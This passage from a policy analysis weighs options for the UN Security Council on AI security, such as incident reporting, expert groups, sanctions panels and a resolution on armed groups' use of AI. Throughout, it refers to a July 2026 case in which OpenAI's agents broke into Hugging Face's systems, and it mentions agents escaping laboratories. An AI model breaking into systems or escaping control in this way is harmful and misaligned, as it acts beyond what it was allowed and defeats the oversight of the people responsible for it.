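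Limits on computing power would do less to control models that already exist. Perrigo reports that many people consider open-source models to be three to six months behind the models that broke into Hugging Face. Users can sometimes remove an open-source model's safeguards. Once thousands of people had copies of a dangerous model, a ban on new chip sales would not take it away from them, though it might limit how many copies they could run.

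The third option is to order states to regulate their own companies, along the lines of resolution 1540. The Council could require every government to make AI developers report serious incidents within a few days and keep their agents' records. This would address the weakness that the Australian case exposed, and it would burden states much less than an embargo. But the Council would depend on national authorities to carry out the order. Two years after the Council adopted resolution 1540, 62 states had not submitted the first report it required.

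Some of those governments were willing to comply but lacked staff, and help with drafting laws would suit them better than threats. For AI, though, whether the United States and China complied would matter more than dozens of missed deadlines elsewhere.

### Hours, days and months

According to Stanciuc, Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days, or roughly one every 25 seconds. No committee of governments could respond at that speed. Engineers have to isolate the affected systems during an attack. The Council could at most help afterwards, by pressing a government to share information or stopping the victim from retaliating against the wrong country.

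The Council can still move quickly when its members agree. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened, 2 August 1990, and imposed sweeping sanctions four days later. It adopted resolution 1373, which imposed counter-terrorism duties on every state, 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Council needs less agreement to hold a meeting than to adopt such measures. Russian drones reportedly entered Polish airspace on the night of 9 September 2025. Poland asked for a meeting on 10 September, and the Council met two days later despite Russia's denials.

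This reply is convincing as far as the Council's own procedures go. But most of the delay in the Australian case came earlier, so faster notice would have saved far more time than speeding up the Council. If Australia had asked for an emergency meeting on the day Albanese spoke and got one two days later, the Council would still have met 99 days after the breach.

It was also clear who was responsible for the invasion of Kuwait. When the facts are unclear, the Council can make mistakes by acting quickly. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spain's government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA, and the Council unanimously adopted a resolution that same day naming ETA as the perpetrator, but Islamist militants had carried out the attack.

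An AI incident could easily lead to a similar mistake, especially if an agent that had escaped from one country's laboratory attacked another country during a crisis. The Council could reduce the risk by condemning the harm, demanding that companies and governments preserve their records, and not naming a culprit until investigators had examined those records.

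## How the Council's work on AI fits with the rest of the UN

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, at least six other UN processes covered some part of AI and security, but none was responsible for telling the Council about the breach. Russia has cited several of these processes as reasons for the Council to stay out of AI. The processes' membership, rules and results help show whether they are an obstacle to Council action.

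### Military AI in the General Assembly

The General Assembly has done the most on military AI, although its resolutions are only recommendations. Resolution 79/239 of December 2024, its first on the subject, encouraged states to address the opportunities of military AI and its risks, including arms races, miscalculation and the spread of the technology to armed groups. In committee, 165 states voted for it and only North Korea and Russia voted against, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

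The UN reported that a second resolution, 80/58, passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to five. This time the United States joined Russia in voting against. The resolution led to three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva in June 2026, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes as the first such gathering under UN auspices. The United States did not attend. Participants discussed ideas ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, and the only point on which participants largely agreed was that further talks would be useful.

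According to its page on the exchanges, the Office for Disarmament Affairs then had to write a factual summary for the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The resolution contained no request to send the summary to the Security Council.

Most states in Geneva wanted a new UN process open to every member, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). But the First Committee meets in October, and a conference in November was due to decide the future of separate talks on autonomous weapons. Because the subject is divided between forums, states had to either set up a new process without knowing what would happen to the existing one, or wait and lose time.

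In 2025 the Assembly also voted on human control of nuclear weapons, one of the few points on which China and the United States had agreed. The resolution passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions, but France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. It demanded human control "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and nuclear-armed states often resist language about giving up their arsenals, so these four votes do not show that the countries want machines to make launch decisions. But for the Council to adopt a resolution on the subject, the permanent members would probably have to write most of it themselves.

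### The autonomous weapons talks

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. Other states can attend, but only the parties decide, and they do so by consensus. Any one party can therefore block a text, which makes agreement harder than in the Council.

A group of government experts has led the work on autonomous weapons since 2017. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in the AI chapter of the *SIPRI Yearbook 2026*, describe growing support for prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restricting the rest. But in 2025 the group was still debating whether to keep the word "lethal" in its description of the weapons. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep it, while most states feared it would exclude systems that only injure people or damage property.

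The convention's review conference in November 2026 was the last realistic chance to meet Guterres's deadline. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported such an agreement or were open to negotiating one.

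The proposal became much weaker during the final night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account, though Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At around 2 a.m., the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

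The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. Only afterwards will states decide whether it should be binding. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quoted Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", but accepted that others might view it less favourably.

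Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could move the talks from Geneva to the General Assembly, where a majority can outvote Russia and the United States. They could also negotiate outside the UN, as states did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The Assembly would also allow a broader discussion. The Geneva talks concentrate on the laws of war, so they largely leave out police use of autonomous weapons and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. Consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended, covered both subjects. Most states still preferred Geneva then.

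### Civilian AI, cyberattacks and peacekeeping

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all states, but the Assembly limited it to non-military AI. Its first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The meeting's main result was the co-chairs' summary, which identified areas of agreement but did not commit governments to anything.

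The line between civilian and military AI is hard to maintain. Anthropic's Claude is a commercial product, but it reportedly also ran inside the Maven targeting software that American forces used against Iran. The Dialogue can discuss the model's civilian uses but not its military ones. The Security Council's mandate has no such limit, which is one of the better arguments for discussing AI there.

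The Dialogue and the Scientific Panel are also disputed. In late November 2026, another Assembly committee approved a resolution supporting both bodies by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that the United States and the European Union had objected. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported that the draft was Russia's. EU governments generally favour UN work on AI, so countries' votes probably did not depend only on whether they supported that work.

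Cyberattacks have the most established UN forum. Russia introduced the Assembly's first resolution on information security in 1998, and six groups of government experts worked on the subject between 2004 and 2021. According to Security Council Report, the process split in 2018, after one of these groups failed to agree on a report. The Assembly adopted an American resolution creating a new expert group and a Russian one creating a working group open to every state. The two bodies had similar tasks and ran in parallel for two years, so some of the UN's duplication came from the rivalry between its most powerful members.

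The Global Mechanism on cyber security has replaced these temporary bodies. It is permanent and open to all UN members, and it decides by consensus. Its eleven voluntary norms, carried over from those bodies, include one that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure through cyber operations. These norms could cover an intelligence service that used AI to attack a power grid, but they would apply less clearly to a commercial model that attacked one by accident.

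The General Assembly has its own forum for peacekeeping, the Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations, in which about 150 states make recommendations by consensus. In 2024 Russia defended the committee's role against the Council's interest in AI for peacekeeping. The committee has some claim to the subject, because its members include most of the countries that supply the troops. But the Council writes the peacekeepers' mandates, and in 2014 Russia itself organised a Council debate on new trends in peacekeeping that covered unarmed drones.

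The last of the six is the UN Disarmament Commission, where all UN members discuss disarmament and make recommendations by consensus.

| Process | Who takes part | How it decides | Main output | Formal link to the Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly talks on military AI | All UN members | Majority vote on resolutions | Resolutions in 2024 and 2025, informal exchanges in 2026 | None beyond the Assembly's general right to alert it |
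| Autonomous weapons talks | 128 treaty parties, with others attending | Consensus | Mandate to draft an instrument by 2028 | None |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All states, with companies, researchers and campaign groups | No binding decisions | Co-chairs' summary | None |
| Global Mechanism on cyber security | All UN members | Consensus | Continues work on eleven voluntary norms | None, reports to the Assembly |
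| Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations | About 150 states | Consensus | Annual recommendations | None, reports to the Assembly |
| UN Disarmament Commission | All UN members | Consensus | No formal session in 2026 | None, reports to the Assembly |

### Whether the other forums stand in the way

Nothing in the Charter stops the Council from acting on a subject that another UN body is discussing. The main restriction is on the Assembly, which under Article 12 should not make recommendations on a dispute that the Council is dealing with unless the Council asks it to. This rule has loosened. In a 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice noted that the two bodies increasingly dealt with the same matters in parallel, and accepted the practice.

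The Charter also gives both the General Assembly and the Security Council a role in arms control. Article 11 lets the Assembly recommend principles on disarmament to states, the Council or both. Article 26 makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans for a system to regulate armaments, though it has hardly used this power. The Council therefore has no legal duty to leave military AI to the Assembly, but a practical reason to let the Assembly write most of the general rules is that every state can take part.

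The Council's record suggests that fragmentation is not the main obstacle, since the Council has not found it easier to act on subjects that have one clear forum. Opponents can argue that it should stay out whether the work elsewhere is well organised or not. India cited the separate climate treaty talks when it voted against the Council's climate resolution in 2021. Russia says states should discuss cyber security in the single permanent forum that now exists for it, but on AI it cites the specialised forums' lack of agreement as a reason to wait.

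Russia can also block the outcome in each of the forums it recommended to the Council, because they all work by consensus. Every other participating state can do the same, which fits Russia's demand for talks on equal terms. But Russia used that power in Geneva to stop negotiations that a clear majority wanted. In June 2026 it proposed the Disarmament Commission as a forum for discussing military AI, although the Commission had been unable to meet formally that year because the United States opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies. Just Security wrote that the proposal may be "mischievous".

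The United States opposes a UN role in AI governance on grounds of sovereignty, not fragmentation. Merging all six processes would not meet that objection and might strengthen it. Fragmentation is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of a Council resolution, and Russia's references to other forums look at least partly like an excuse.

The UN's work on AI is spread across several bodies, which makes the Council's work harder. Security Council Report points out that no process covers emerging technologies as a whole in the way that the General Assembly has covered cyber security, so Council members have no single analysis to rely on. A diplomat preparing for a meeting on an AI-enabled attack might need to follow the cyber talks in New York, the weapons talks in Geneva and the Scientific Panel's reports. Just Security also warns of "process fatigue", because states of all sizes already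 struggle to take part properly in so many working groups.

### What the Council's own machinery lacks

According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, the Council has no systematic way to use what these bodies produce. For example, a serious disagreement in the Assembly's talks on military AI leads to a Council meeting only if a Council member notices it and decides to raise it.

Other general subjects have more institutional support. The Secretary-General reports to the Council every year on the protection of civilians, for example, which gives members a regular occasion for debate. On children and armed conflict, he also names the armed forces and groups responsible for serious abuses, and a working group of Council members follows up. AI has no agenda item, regular report or formal subsidiary body. The informal expert group that first met in November 2026 may fill part of this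 gap, but it depends on its members' continued interest.

A reporting requirement would probably help more than an agenda item. Council members already hold meetings on AI without an agenda item, but a regular report would give UN staff a reason to collect evidence between meetings and let members compare one year with the next.

AI is also largely missing from the Council's work on particular countries. When the Council renews a peacekeeping mission, it usually tells the Secretary-General what to report on. If it does not include AI, the mission's staff decide whether to mention it. Suppose militias in two countries use AI to fake recordings of their country's president ordering a massacre. If one mission reported the recordings as disinformation and the other left them out, Council members would not learn that the tactic was spreading.

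The joint statement of December 2025 shows how limited the Council's commitment is. Slovenia initiated it on the last day of its term, with support from Denmark, France and Greece. The Stimson Center notes that the four promised to "remain seized" of (keep under consideration) AI's implications for the Council's mandate, but took no position on how to govern AI. From January 2027, France will be the only one of the four still on the Council.

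### A shrinking budget

New work on AI would also compete for limited money. In October 2025, officials announced plans to withdraw about a quarter of the UN's peacekeepers for lack of money. The Assembly then approved a regular budget of about $3.45 billion for 2026, down from about $3.7 billion in 2025. In January 2026, Guterres warned governments that the UN faced "imminent financial collapse" because members had not paid their dues.

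The Council can create an expert panel, but it cannot pay for one alone. The Secretariat estimates the cost, and the Assembly's budget committee, which normally works by consensus, reviews it. A government that failed to block the panel in the Council could try to cut the panel's staff in the committee. The United States has particular influence because it is assessed for 22 per cent of the regular budget and owes most of the unpaid dues. Its late payments can slow work it opposes, even without a vote.

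Funding shortages have already disrupted talks on AI. In 2017, the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons had to cancel its first meeting because several states had not paid their share of the convention's costs.

Money is less of an obstacle to small tasks. A small expert panel typically costs a few million dollars a year at most, or roughly a thousandth of the UN's regular budget. An annual report by existing staff would cost less, though it would take them away from other work. Money would be a serious obstacle to an inspection body. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has a regular budget of more than €400 million a year. The UN could not create a similar body for AI without a large new source of funds.

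### How the Council dealt with small arms

Small arms, such as rifles and pistols, are a useful comparison because the Assembly and the Council both worked on them for years. The Netherlands put the subject on the Council's agenda in 1999. In July 2001, a conference convened by the Assembly adopted by consensus a voluntary programme of action against the illicit trade. It covered marking weapons, managing stockpiles and controlling exports. Before adopting it, states dropped language on civilian ownership and on sales to armed groups because the United States objected.

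The Council acted on particular wars before the Assembly had finished. It banned arms sales to Liberia in 1992 and to Sierra Leone in 1997, and imposed an embargo on armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2003. It also gave peacekeepers the task of disarming fighters. By early 2002, the UN mission in Sierra Leone had helped to disarm more than 75,000 people.

The Council adopted its first resolution on small arms in general only in September 2013, by fourteen votes to none with Russia abstaining. By then the Assembly had already developed many of the general rules. That March, Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it in April by 154 votes to three. The Council's resolution urged states to consider joining the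 treaty. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could also take a text to the Assembly if the Geneva talks fail again.

This history suggests that the Council can do useful work while other bodies are still debating general rules. For example, it could ban the supply of AI targeting systems to one side in a civil war without defining acceptable military AI for everyone. The permanent members have generally accepted embargoes on other countries more readily than limits on their own arms industries, and AI is unlikely to be different.

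Small arms are in some ways easier to control than AI models. A UN inspector can count rifles and trace their serial numbers, and peacekeepers can destroy them, but a group that surrendered one copy of an AI model could keep another. The Council's general work on small arms has also been discouragingly slow. It took 14 years to go from a new agenda item to a resolution, and AI has changed greatly in the three years since the Council's first meeting on it.

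Agreement can also weaken on established subjects. In October 2026, the Assembly's First Committee voted 178 to one for its yearly resolution on the illicit trade in small arms, with only the United States opposed. The committee had approved it without a vote in each of the previous four years, according to a Japanese-language report by 日本時事新聞, *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). Some American resistance to UN work on AI therefore seems to be part of a wider change in policy.

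### Agreements outside the UN

Governments have also made arrangements in smaller groups. The Netherlands started a series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023, and Kenya plans to host the fourth in April 2027. Companies and researchers can take part more easily than in UN negotiations, but the organisers have not invited Russia. The United States led a separate declaration on military AI but has since suspended its efforts.

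The most relevant new arrangement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

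The Call could relieve the Council of some work. It addresses the main request of the experts who briefed members in September, which was for incident alerts, and companies can sign it directly without waiting for their governments to agree. But it might have helped little in the Australian case. OpenAI took about eight weeks to document that breach, so a promise to send prompt alerts could have shortened only the last four weeks of the delay.

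The Call could also weaken the case for Council action if governments treat it as enough. France, which convened the September briefing, now has a smaller forum where Russia and China cannot block a text. But an alert shared among the signatories may not reach the other 187 UN members, and Russia and China already complain about small groups writing rules for everyone. The Center on International Cooperation suggests that such separate efforts might eventually be brought together in UN processes open to all member states.

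The Council could help by asking every state to adopt the Call's commitment to share alerts, much as it encouraged states to consider joining the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. But the United States did not sign the Call and could veto such a resolution too.

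## Ways to act without a new mandate

Council members who expect a veto can still work on AI, mostly in ways that need no new resolution. Two organisations argued for this in 2026. Security Council Report made ten recommendations in March, and said the question was less whether technology belongs in the Council than how members can deal with it more consistently in their existing work. In September the NYU Center on International Cooperation called adapting existing tools the "most realistic path forward".

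Most of the tools already exist. But the Council's expert panels and peacekeepers work on countries at war or under sanctions, while the leading AI companies are mostly in the United States and China. Adapting these tools would therefore help much more with a militia's fake videos than with an AI model that escapes from a laboratory in California.

| Proposal | Whose consent it needs | What it leaves unsolved |
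|---|---|---|
| Informal expert group on technology | Only the members that take part | Cannot adopt texts or demand information |
| Shared pledges by Council presidents | Only the members that sign | Does not commit presidents that have not signed |
| Raising an incident under "any other business" | Generally no one's, beyond the member raising it | No public record or decision |
| Closed dialogue after an incident | In practice all fifteen members, since all of them attend | States and companies can decline to answer |
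| Regular briefings on AI | Nine votes if a member objects to a speaker, but a Council text for a standing report | No means of checking what companies say |
| AI questions for sanctions panels and missions | Nine votes and no veto, usually at a renewal | Covers only countries already on the agenda |
| Resolution on armed groups' use of AI | Nine votes and no veto | Relies on national enforcement and does not cover accidents |

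### The expert group and its predecessors

The informal expert group on technology, which first met in November 2026, matches Security Council Report's first recommendation. Under that proposal, members' specialists would meet soon after a serious incident, or before the Council renews the mandate of a mission to which technology matters. The Office for Disarmament Affairs could coordinate the meetings and bring in sanctions experts, peacekeepers and companies. The specialists would not negotiate. The chairs could circulate a summary of the issues and options without saying who had argued for what, so no government would have to approve it.

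Britain started a similar group on the protection of civilians in January 2009, after the Secretary-General recommended one. Before mandate renewals, the UN's humanitarian office briefs the group on the main dangers to civilians and what the Council could do about them. Security Council Report credits the group with helping members include protection more systematically in their texts.

That is a real result, but the group had a lot to build on. The Council had told peacekeepers in Sierra Leone to protect civilians as early as 1999, and in 2002 the UN's humanitarian office compiled the language on protection that members had already agreed. A diplomat could leave one of the group's meetings knowing what the problem was, which mission could respond and what wording other members would probably accept. The Council has no such mission for frontier AI, and its members have agreed on hardly any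 wording.

The expert group on climate and security, which Germany and other members launched in 2020, is a closer comparison, because permanent members also disagree about whether climate change belongs in the Council. The group has lasted, and states outside the Council receive regular briefings on its work. But Russia still vetoed the climate resolution in December 2021, about a year after the group started. Later Council texts include climate language, but this is hard to attribute to the group because a 2017 resolution on the Lake Chad region already included such language.

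A third group, on women, peace and security, has already discussed technology in a particular country. In November 2023, its participants heard that women standing for election in the Democratic Republic of the Congo faced hate speech and harassment, online and offline. The UN mission there had shared information about specific incidents with the authorities and supported "situation rooms" to help detect and respond to attacks on women voters, candidates and observers. The group could discuss the problem in this detail because the UN had staff in the country.

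The technology group would probably get results fastest on cases like AI-generated disinformation in the Congo's conflict. The Congo is on the Council until the end of 2027 and could ask the group to examine the problem. Frontier AI would be harder to examine because the group would depend on companies and governments to volunteer information. Attendance is also voluntary, so if Russia or the United States stayed away, the group would mostly be informing governments that already wanted the Council to do more.

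### Pledges between presidencies

Formal meetings on AI have depended on which state held the presidency. Security Council Report suggests that interested members sign shared commitments to reduce this dependence. They could promise to hold an open debate on technology every year, ask UN officials about AI during country briefings, and write a short handover note at the end of each presidency. France, for example, could have given Latvia a list of questions that its September 2026 briefing had left open, such as who should receive reports of AI incidents.

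The model is a pledge that Ireland, Kenya and Mexico made on 31 August 2021 to make women, peace and security a priority throughout their upcoming consecutive presidencies. Albania, Niger, Norway and the United Arab Emirates issued a second statement that December. More than 20 current and former members, including permanent members, have since endorsed the commitments.

The pledge spread well, but Security Council Report calls its implementation "uneven" and says some commitments received little substantive follow-through. More recently, the signatories have often held strategy meetings and joint press appearances rather than changing how the Council handles its daily business. These are useful signs of support, but they add nothing to peacekeepers' instructions.

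Pledges on AI would have a weaker basis than the 2021 pledges on women, peace and security. The Council has adopted resolutions on that subject since 2000, so the 2021 signatories were promising to carry out decisions the whole Council had already made. On AI, signatories could cite little more than the 2024 promise to take scientific advances into account "more systematically". They would have to write most of the commitments themselves, and Russia could dismiss these as the views of a few governments.

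Still, a pledge would be easy to make, and it would be more useful if others could check whether the signatories had kept it. France and the United Kingdom draft many of the Council's texts on particular countries. If they promised to propose a question about AI whenever they drafted a mission's mandate, anyone could compare the mandates with the promise.

### The first days after an incident

"Any other business" is probably the easiest way to bring an AI incident to the Council, since a member can generally raise a subject there without the others' consent. Members have used it to follow events in Burkina Faso, Guinea and Nepal. If an American company's AI agent disabled hospital computers in Riga, Latvia could use its seat to raise the matter without first persuading anyone that AI belonged on the agenda. A country without a seat, such as Australia, would have to ask a member to raise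 the matter for it.

UN officials can use this format too. In October 2023 the UN's heads of peacekeeping and operational support asked to brief members on the difficulties of withdrawing the mission from Mali, and Brazil, which held the presidency, arranged the briefing. Security Council Report proposes that the Secretary-General request a similar briefing on technological threats to UN staff, for instance if an armed group used a swarm of AI-guided drones against peacekeepers. This would be particularly useful when no government wanted to raise the issue itself.

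After an AI incident, members could hold an informal interactive dialogue to question officials from the countries concerned. This format is less politically sensitive than a formal private meeting, which would officially put the situation before the Council. Members have used it to discuss drones and AI in conflict prevention, but are not known to have used it after an AI incident.

A closed dialogue might suit a loss-of-control incident because a company's engineers could describe a weakness without publicizing it to attackers. However, other countries running the same software would not hear the warning. Members could partly solve this by agreeing at the end of the meeting on what to tell other governments. But nobody could make the company attend, and a permanent member embarrassed by the incident could use the privacy to avoid public criticism.

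Neither format helps if the victim does not know about the attack, as Australia did not for 12 weeks.

### AI in briefings, missions and sanctions

A Council president can invite a UN official to speak about AI at any time, but a standing report would need a Council text. Slovenia wanted regular briefings on AI, and Mozambique told the Council in October 2024 that it should also produce reports on scientific advances for the whole international community. One member got a request for an annual briefing removed from the Swiss statement that month, so such a request would probably have a better chance in a resolution, which an elected member cannot block alone.

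The Council already gets some regular information about AI through its counter-terrorism work, because the Secretary-General reports twice a year on the threat from Islamic State. When members discussed the report in February 2026, speakers cited the group's increased use of advanced AI (United Nations, 2026). In August, the official presenting the next report said that terrorist groups were exploiting advances in AI (United Nations, 2026). These reports give members a reason to discuss AI every six months, though only as a terrorist threat.

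The NYU Center on International Cooperation wants the Council to make similar use of its sanctions experts. The Council usually renews their mandates every year or so, and the member drafting the renewal could add a sentence asking them to report on AI. The Council could ask its Libya experts, for example, whether smugglers were using AI to forge shipping documents. If the experts checked each year, members could see whether the practice was spreading.

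Some sanctions experts already report on AI under their general mandates, and they might feel less free to continue if one Council member proposed a sentence explicitly permitting this and another had it removed. The sentence would be most useful where experts have ignored AI or where a government has accused them of exceeding their mandate. In 2024, Slovenia suggested that the Council consider listing cybercriminals under its sanctions regimes. Listing them would give the experts' findings more force, but the sanctions committees normally need all fifteen members to agree before adding a name.

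The Council could also use mission mandates to ask a mission to report on AI-generated disinformation, or to help local authorities respond to it. Its presidential statements on technology in peacekeeping in 2021 and on missions' communications in 2022 already contain some of the wording. Security Council Report recommends that the UN Secretariat collect such passages in a reference guide, as the humanitarian office did for the protection of civilians. The Secretariat could do this without a Council mandate, and diplomats could then propose language that every member had accepted before.

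Members can also ask about technology in meetings called for other reasons. In January 2026 the Council held an emergency meeting on an American military operation in Venezuela. According to the Stimson Center, cyber operations reportedly supported the military operation. A member could use such a meeting to ask whether AI had selected any targets, though the accused government could refuse to answer.

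The NYU Center on International Cooperation would start with the UN's use of AI in its own work, which has had some success. For example, AI-assisted online discussions in Libya each let more than 1,000 people contribute their views. But even this work is controversial. Early drafts of the Swiss statement linked scientific advances to peace operations, early warning and conflict prevention, and negotiators deleted that passage at one member's request.

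China's main concern has been sovereignty. In 2021 it told the Council that UN missions should consult host countries before using technology for surveillance. Writing this requirement into a mandate might win China's support, but it would make the technology less useful where the host government was attacking civilians or spreading false videos.

More ambitious ideas face practical problems. An independent study for a 2025 peacekeeping conference in Berlin described "digital blue helmets" who might protect computer networks or help governments identify attackers. Some governments doubted this was feasible, and Security Council Report thinks financial constraints will make such models difficult to adopt soon. There are also fewer missions to adapt. The UN's mission in Mali ended in 2023, and the Council has decided to end its force's operations in southern Lebanon on 31 December 2026.

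The NYU Center on International Cooperation also wants members to clarify when AI could lead to an Article 39 determination. This would be much harder than adding a question to a mandate, since permanent members benefit from deciding case by case what counts as a threat to the peace. The expert group could make a modest start by working through hypothetical incidents. If most specialists agreed that a month-long hospital outage would qualify but a two-day one would not, their ambassadors would at least have a likely starting point for debate.

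### What members agree on about terrorism

On 11 September 2026, the 25th anniversary of the attacks on the United States, the Council adopted a presidential statement on terrorism. According to Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026), members expressed deep concern about terrorists' growing use of new technologies, particularly the internet. They also mentioned terrorists' use of drones to attack critical infrastructure and to traffic drugs and arms. They stressed that states had to cooperate against such uses, but recognised that new technology could also help counter terrorism.

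Council members had already unanimously adopted a presidential statement on terrorism in January 2025, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Presidential Statement* (2025). Agreement on terrorism is therefore less rare than Global Issues implied when it described the later statement beforehand as the Council's first on the subject in five years.

It is unclear from published accounts whether members named AI. Xinhua's summary of the presidential statement does not mention it, although speakers at the meeting were expected to cover militants' use of AI, among other subjects. Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones* quoted a unanimous press statement from the same day, which called for an "effective system" to counter terrorists' use of new technologies, including AI. The two outlets may have been describing different texts. If members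 named AI only in the press statement, they did so in a text that does not count as a Council decision. Neither account mentions members telling AI companies to do anything.

In December 2025, members also unanimously extended the mandate of the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate, whose staff work on this subject, until January 2029, according to the Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Adoption of UNSC products* (2025). All five permanent members therefore voted to keep a UN body that works with technology companies, 21 months after Russia closed the panel on North Korea.

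The committee that the directorate supports, which includes all fifteen Council members, could do more on AI without a new resolution. In India in October 2022, it adopted a declaration on terrorists' use of new technologies, in which it promised non-binding guidelines for governments. It adopted guidelines on drones in December 2023. It could try to write similar guidelines on AI, for example on how police should preserve chatbot records after an attack, but any member could block them.

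The Council agrees more easily on terrorism because no permanent member wants to defend the groups concerned, and the Council's texts do not restrict the permanent members' own armed forces. But UN members have never agreed on a general definition of terrorism. A government could use vague rules on "terrorist" AI against journalists or opposition parties, so the Council would need to define the prohibited conduct carefully.

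### A resolution on armed groups' use of AI

Morocco suggested a resolution like Resolution 1540 on armed groups' use of AI. This is the most ambitious proposal here and the only one that would need an entirely new resolution. In its narrowest version, the Council would use Chapter VII to require every state to outlaw the use of AI by such groups to develop weapons of mass destruction, punish anyone who knowingly helps them, and report on its laws to a committee.

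A narrow version of such a resolution has some support. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued in September 2026 that AI makes it easier to acquire expertise in biology, chemistry and cyber operations that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-developed biological weapons would also fit in the resolution.

At that meeting, Russia's representative said that states should decide nationally how to keep AI under human control, and that dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, 尚 and 谭 reported. A resolution like 1540 would fit the first point, because each state would write its own laws. But the Council's fifteen members would decide what those laws had to achieve, and Russia could object to that.

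States must already prohibit terrorists from making biological weapons, with or without AI, so a resolution that only repeated this would be fairly easy to adopt but would change very little. To do more, the Council would have to require states to regulate the companies that supply AI, for instance by making them test whether a model could help someone produce a pathogen and report customers who tried to use it that way. The American and Chinese governments would examine those duties much more closely than a repeat of existing ones.

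AI is also harder to control than the materials covered by resolution 1540. Ukraine's foreign minister told the UN Security Council in 2025 that weapons of mass destruction are difficult to acquire and transfer, whereas AI "has no physical borders". Customs officers can stop a shipment of laboratory equipment, but they can't stop someone from downloading a model. However, an armed group with instructions from an AI model would still need equipment and biological material to make a biological weapon. The Council could require states to make sellers of custom-made DNA check their orders and customers, which would help even if the group used a model that nobody could withdraw from circulation.

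The committee that oversees resolution 1540 could begin some of this work under its current mandate, which runs until November 2032. In 2016, the Council asked it to take note of how non-state actors might exploit rapid advances in science and technology. It could use its comprehensive review, due around the end of 2027, to ask states whether their laws against helping terrorists cover AI services, and publish the answers. States would not have to change their laws as a result, and the committee works by consensus, so any member could block the question.

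None of these options would deal with a state's own use of AI, or with a company that accidentally lost control of a model. The case for starting with armed groups is that Council members are more likely to agree on them, even if other threats are more dangerous.

### Whether informal work replaces decisions

Critics can fairly object that these steps would give governments more places to talk and an excuse not to decide anything. The Council has already held at least eight meetings on AI. Opponents of a resolution could say that the expert group was handling the matter, and supporters could show voters that they were active without risking a dispute with Washington or Moscow. Small missions would also have to send diplomats to another meeting.

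One reply is that informal work can replace a decision only if members would otherwise have made one, and no binding resolution on AI was close to adoption when the technology group first met. The Stimson Center sees a similar advantage in the joint statement of December 2025, because it allowed interested members to monitor AI without first settling who should govern it.

Preparation can make a later decision possible. The Council was able to adopt resolution 1373 so soon after the attacks of September 2001 partly because its drafters borrowed from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing. Few states had ratified the treaty, but its wording was ready when the politics changed. The technology group could likewise draft a short resolution for use after a serious AI incident. It would require states to make companies preserve their records and warn other countries at risk.

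This reply works only if the group produces something members can use. It could draft the resolution, propose questions for sanctions panels, or keep a list of engineers willing to brief the Council at short notice. Two likely supporters, Latvia and the Congo, leave the Council on 31 December 2027, 13 months after the group's first meeting.
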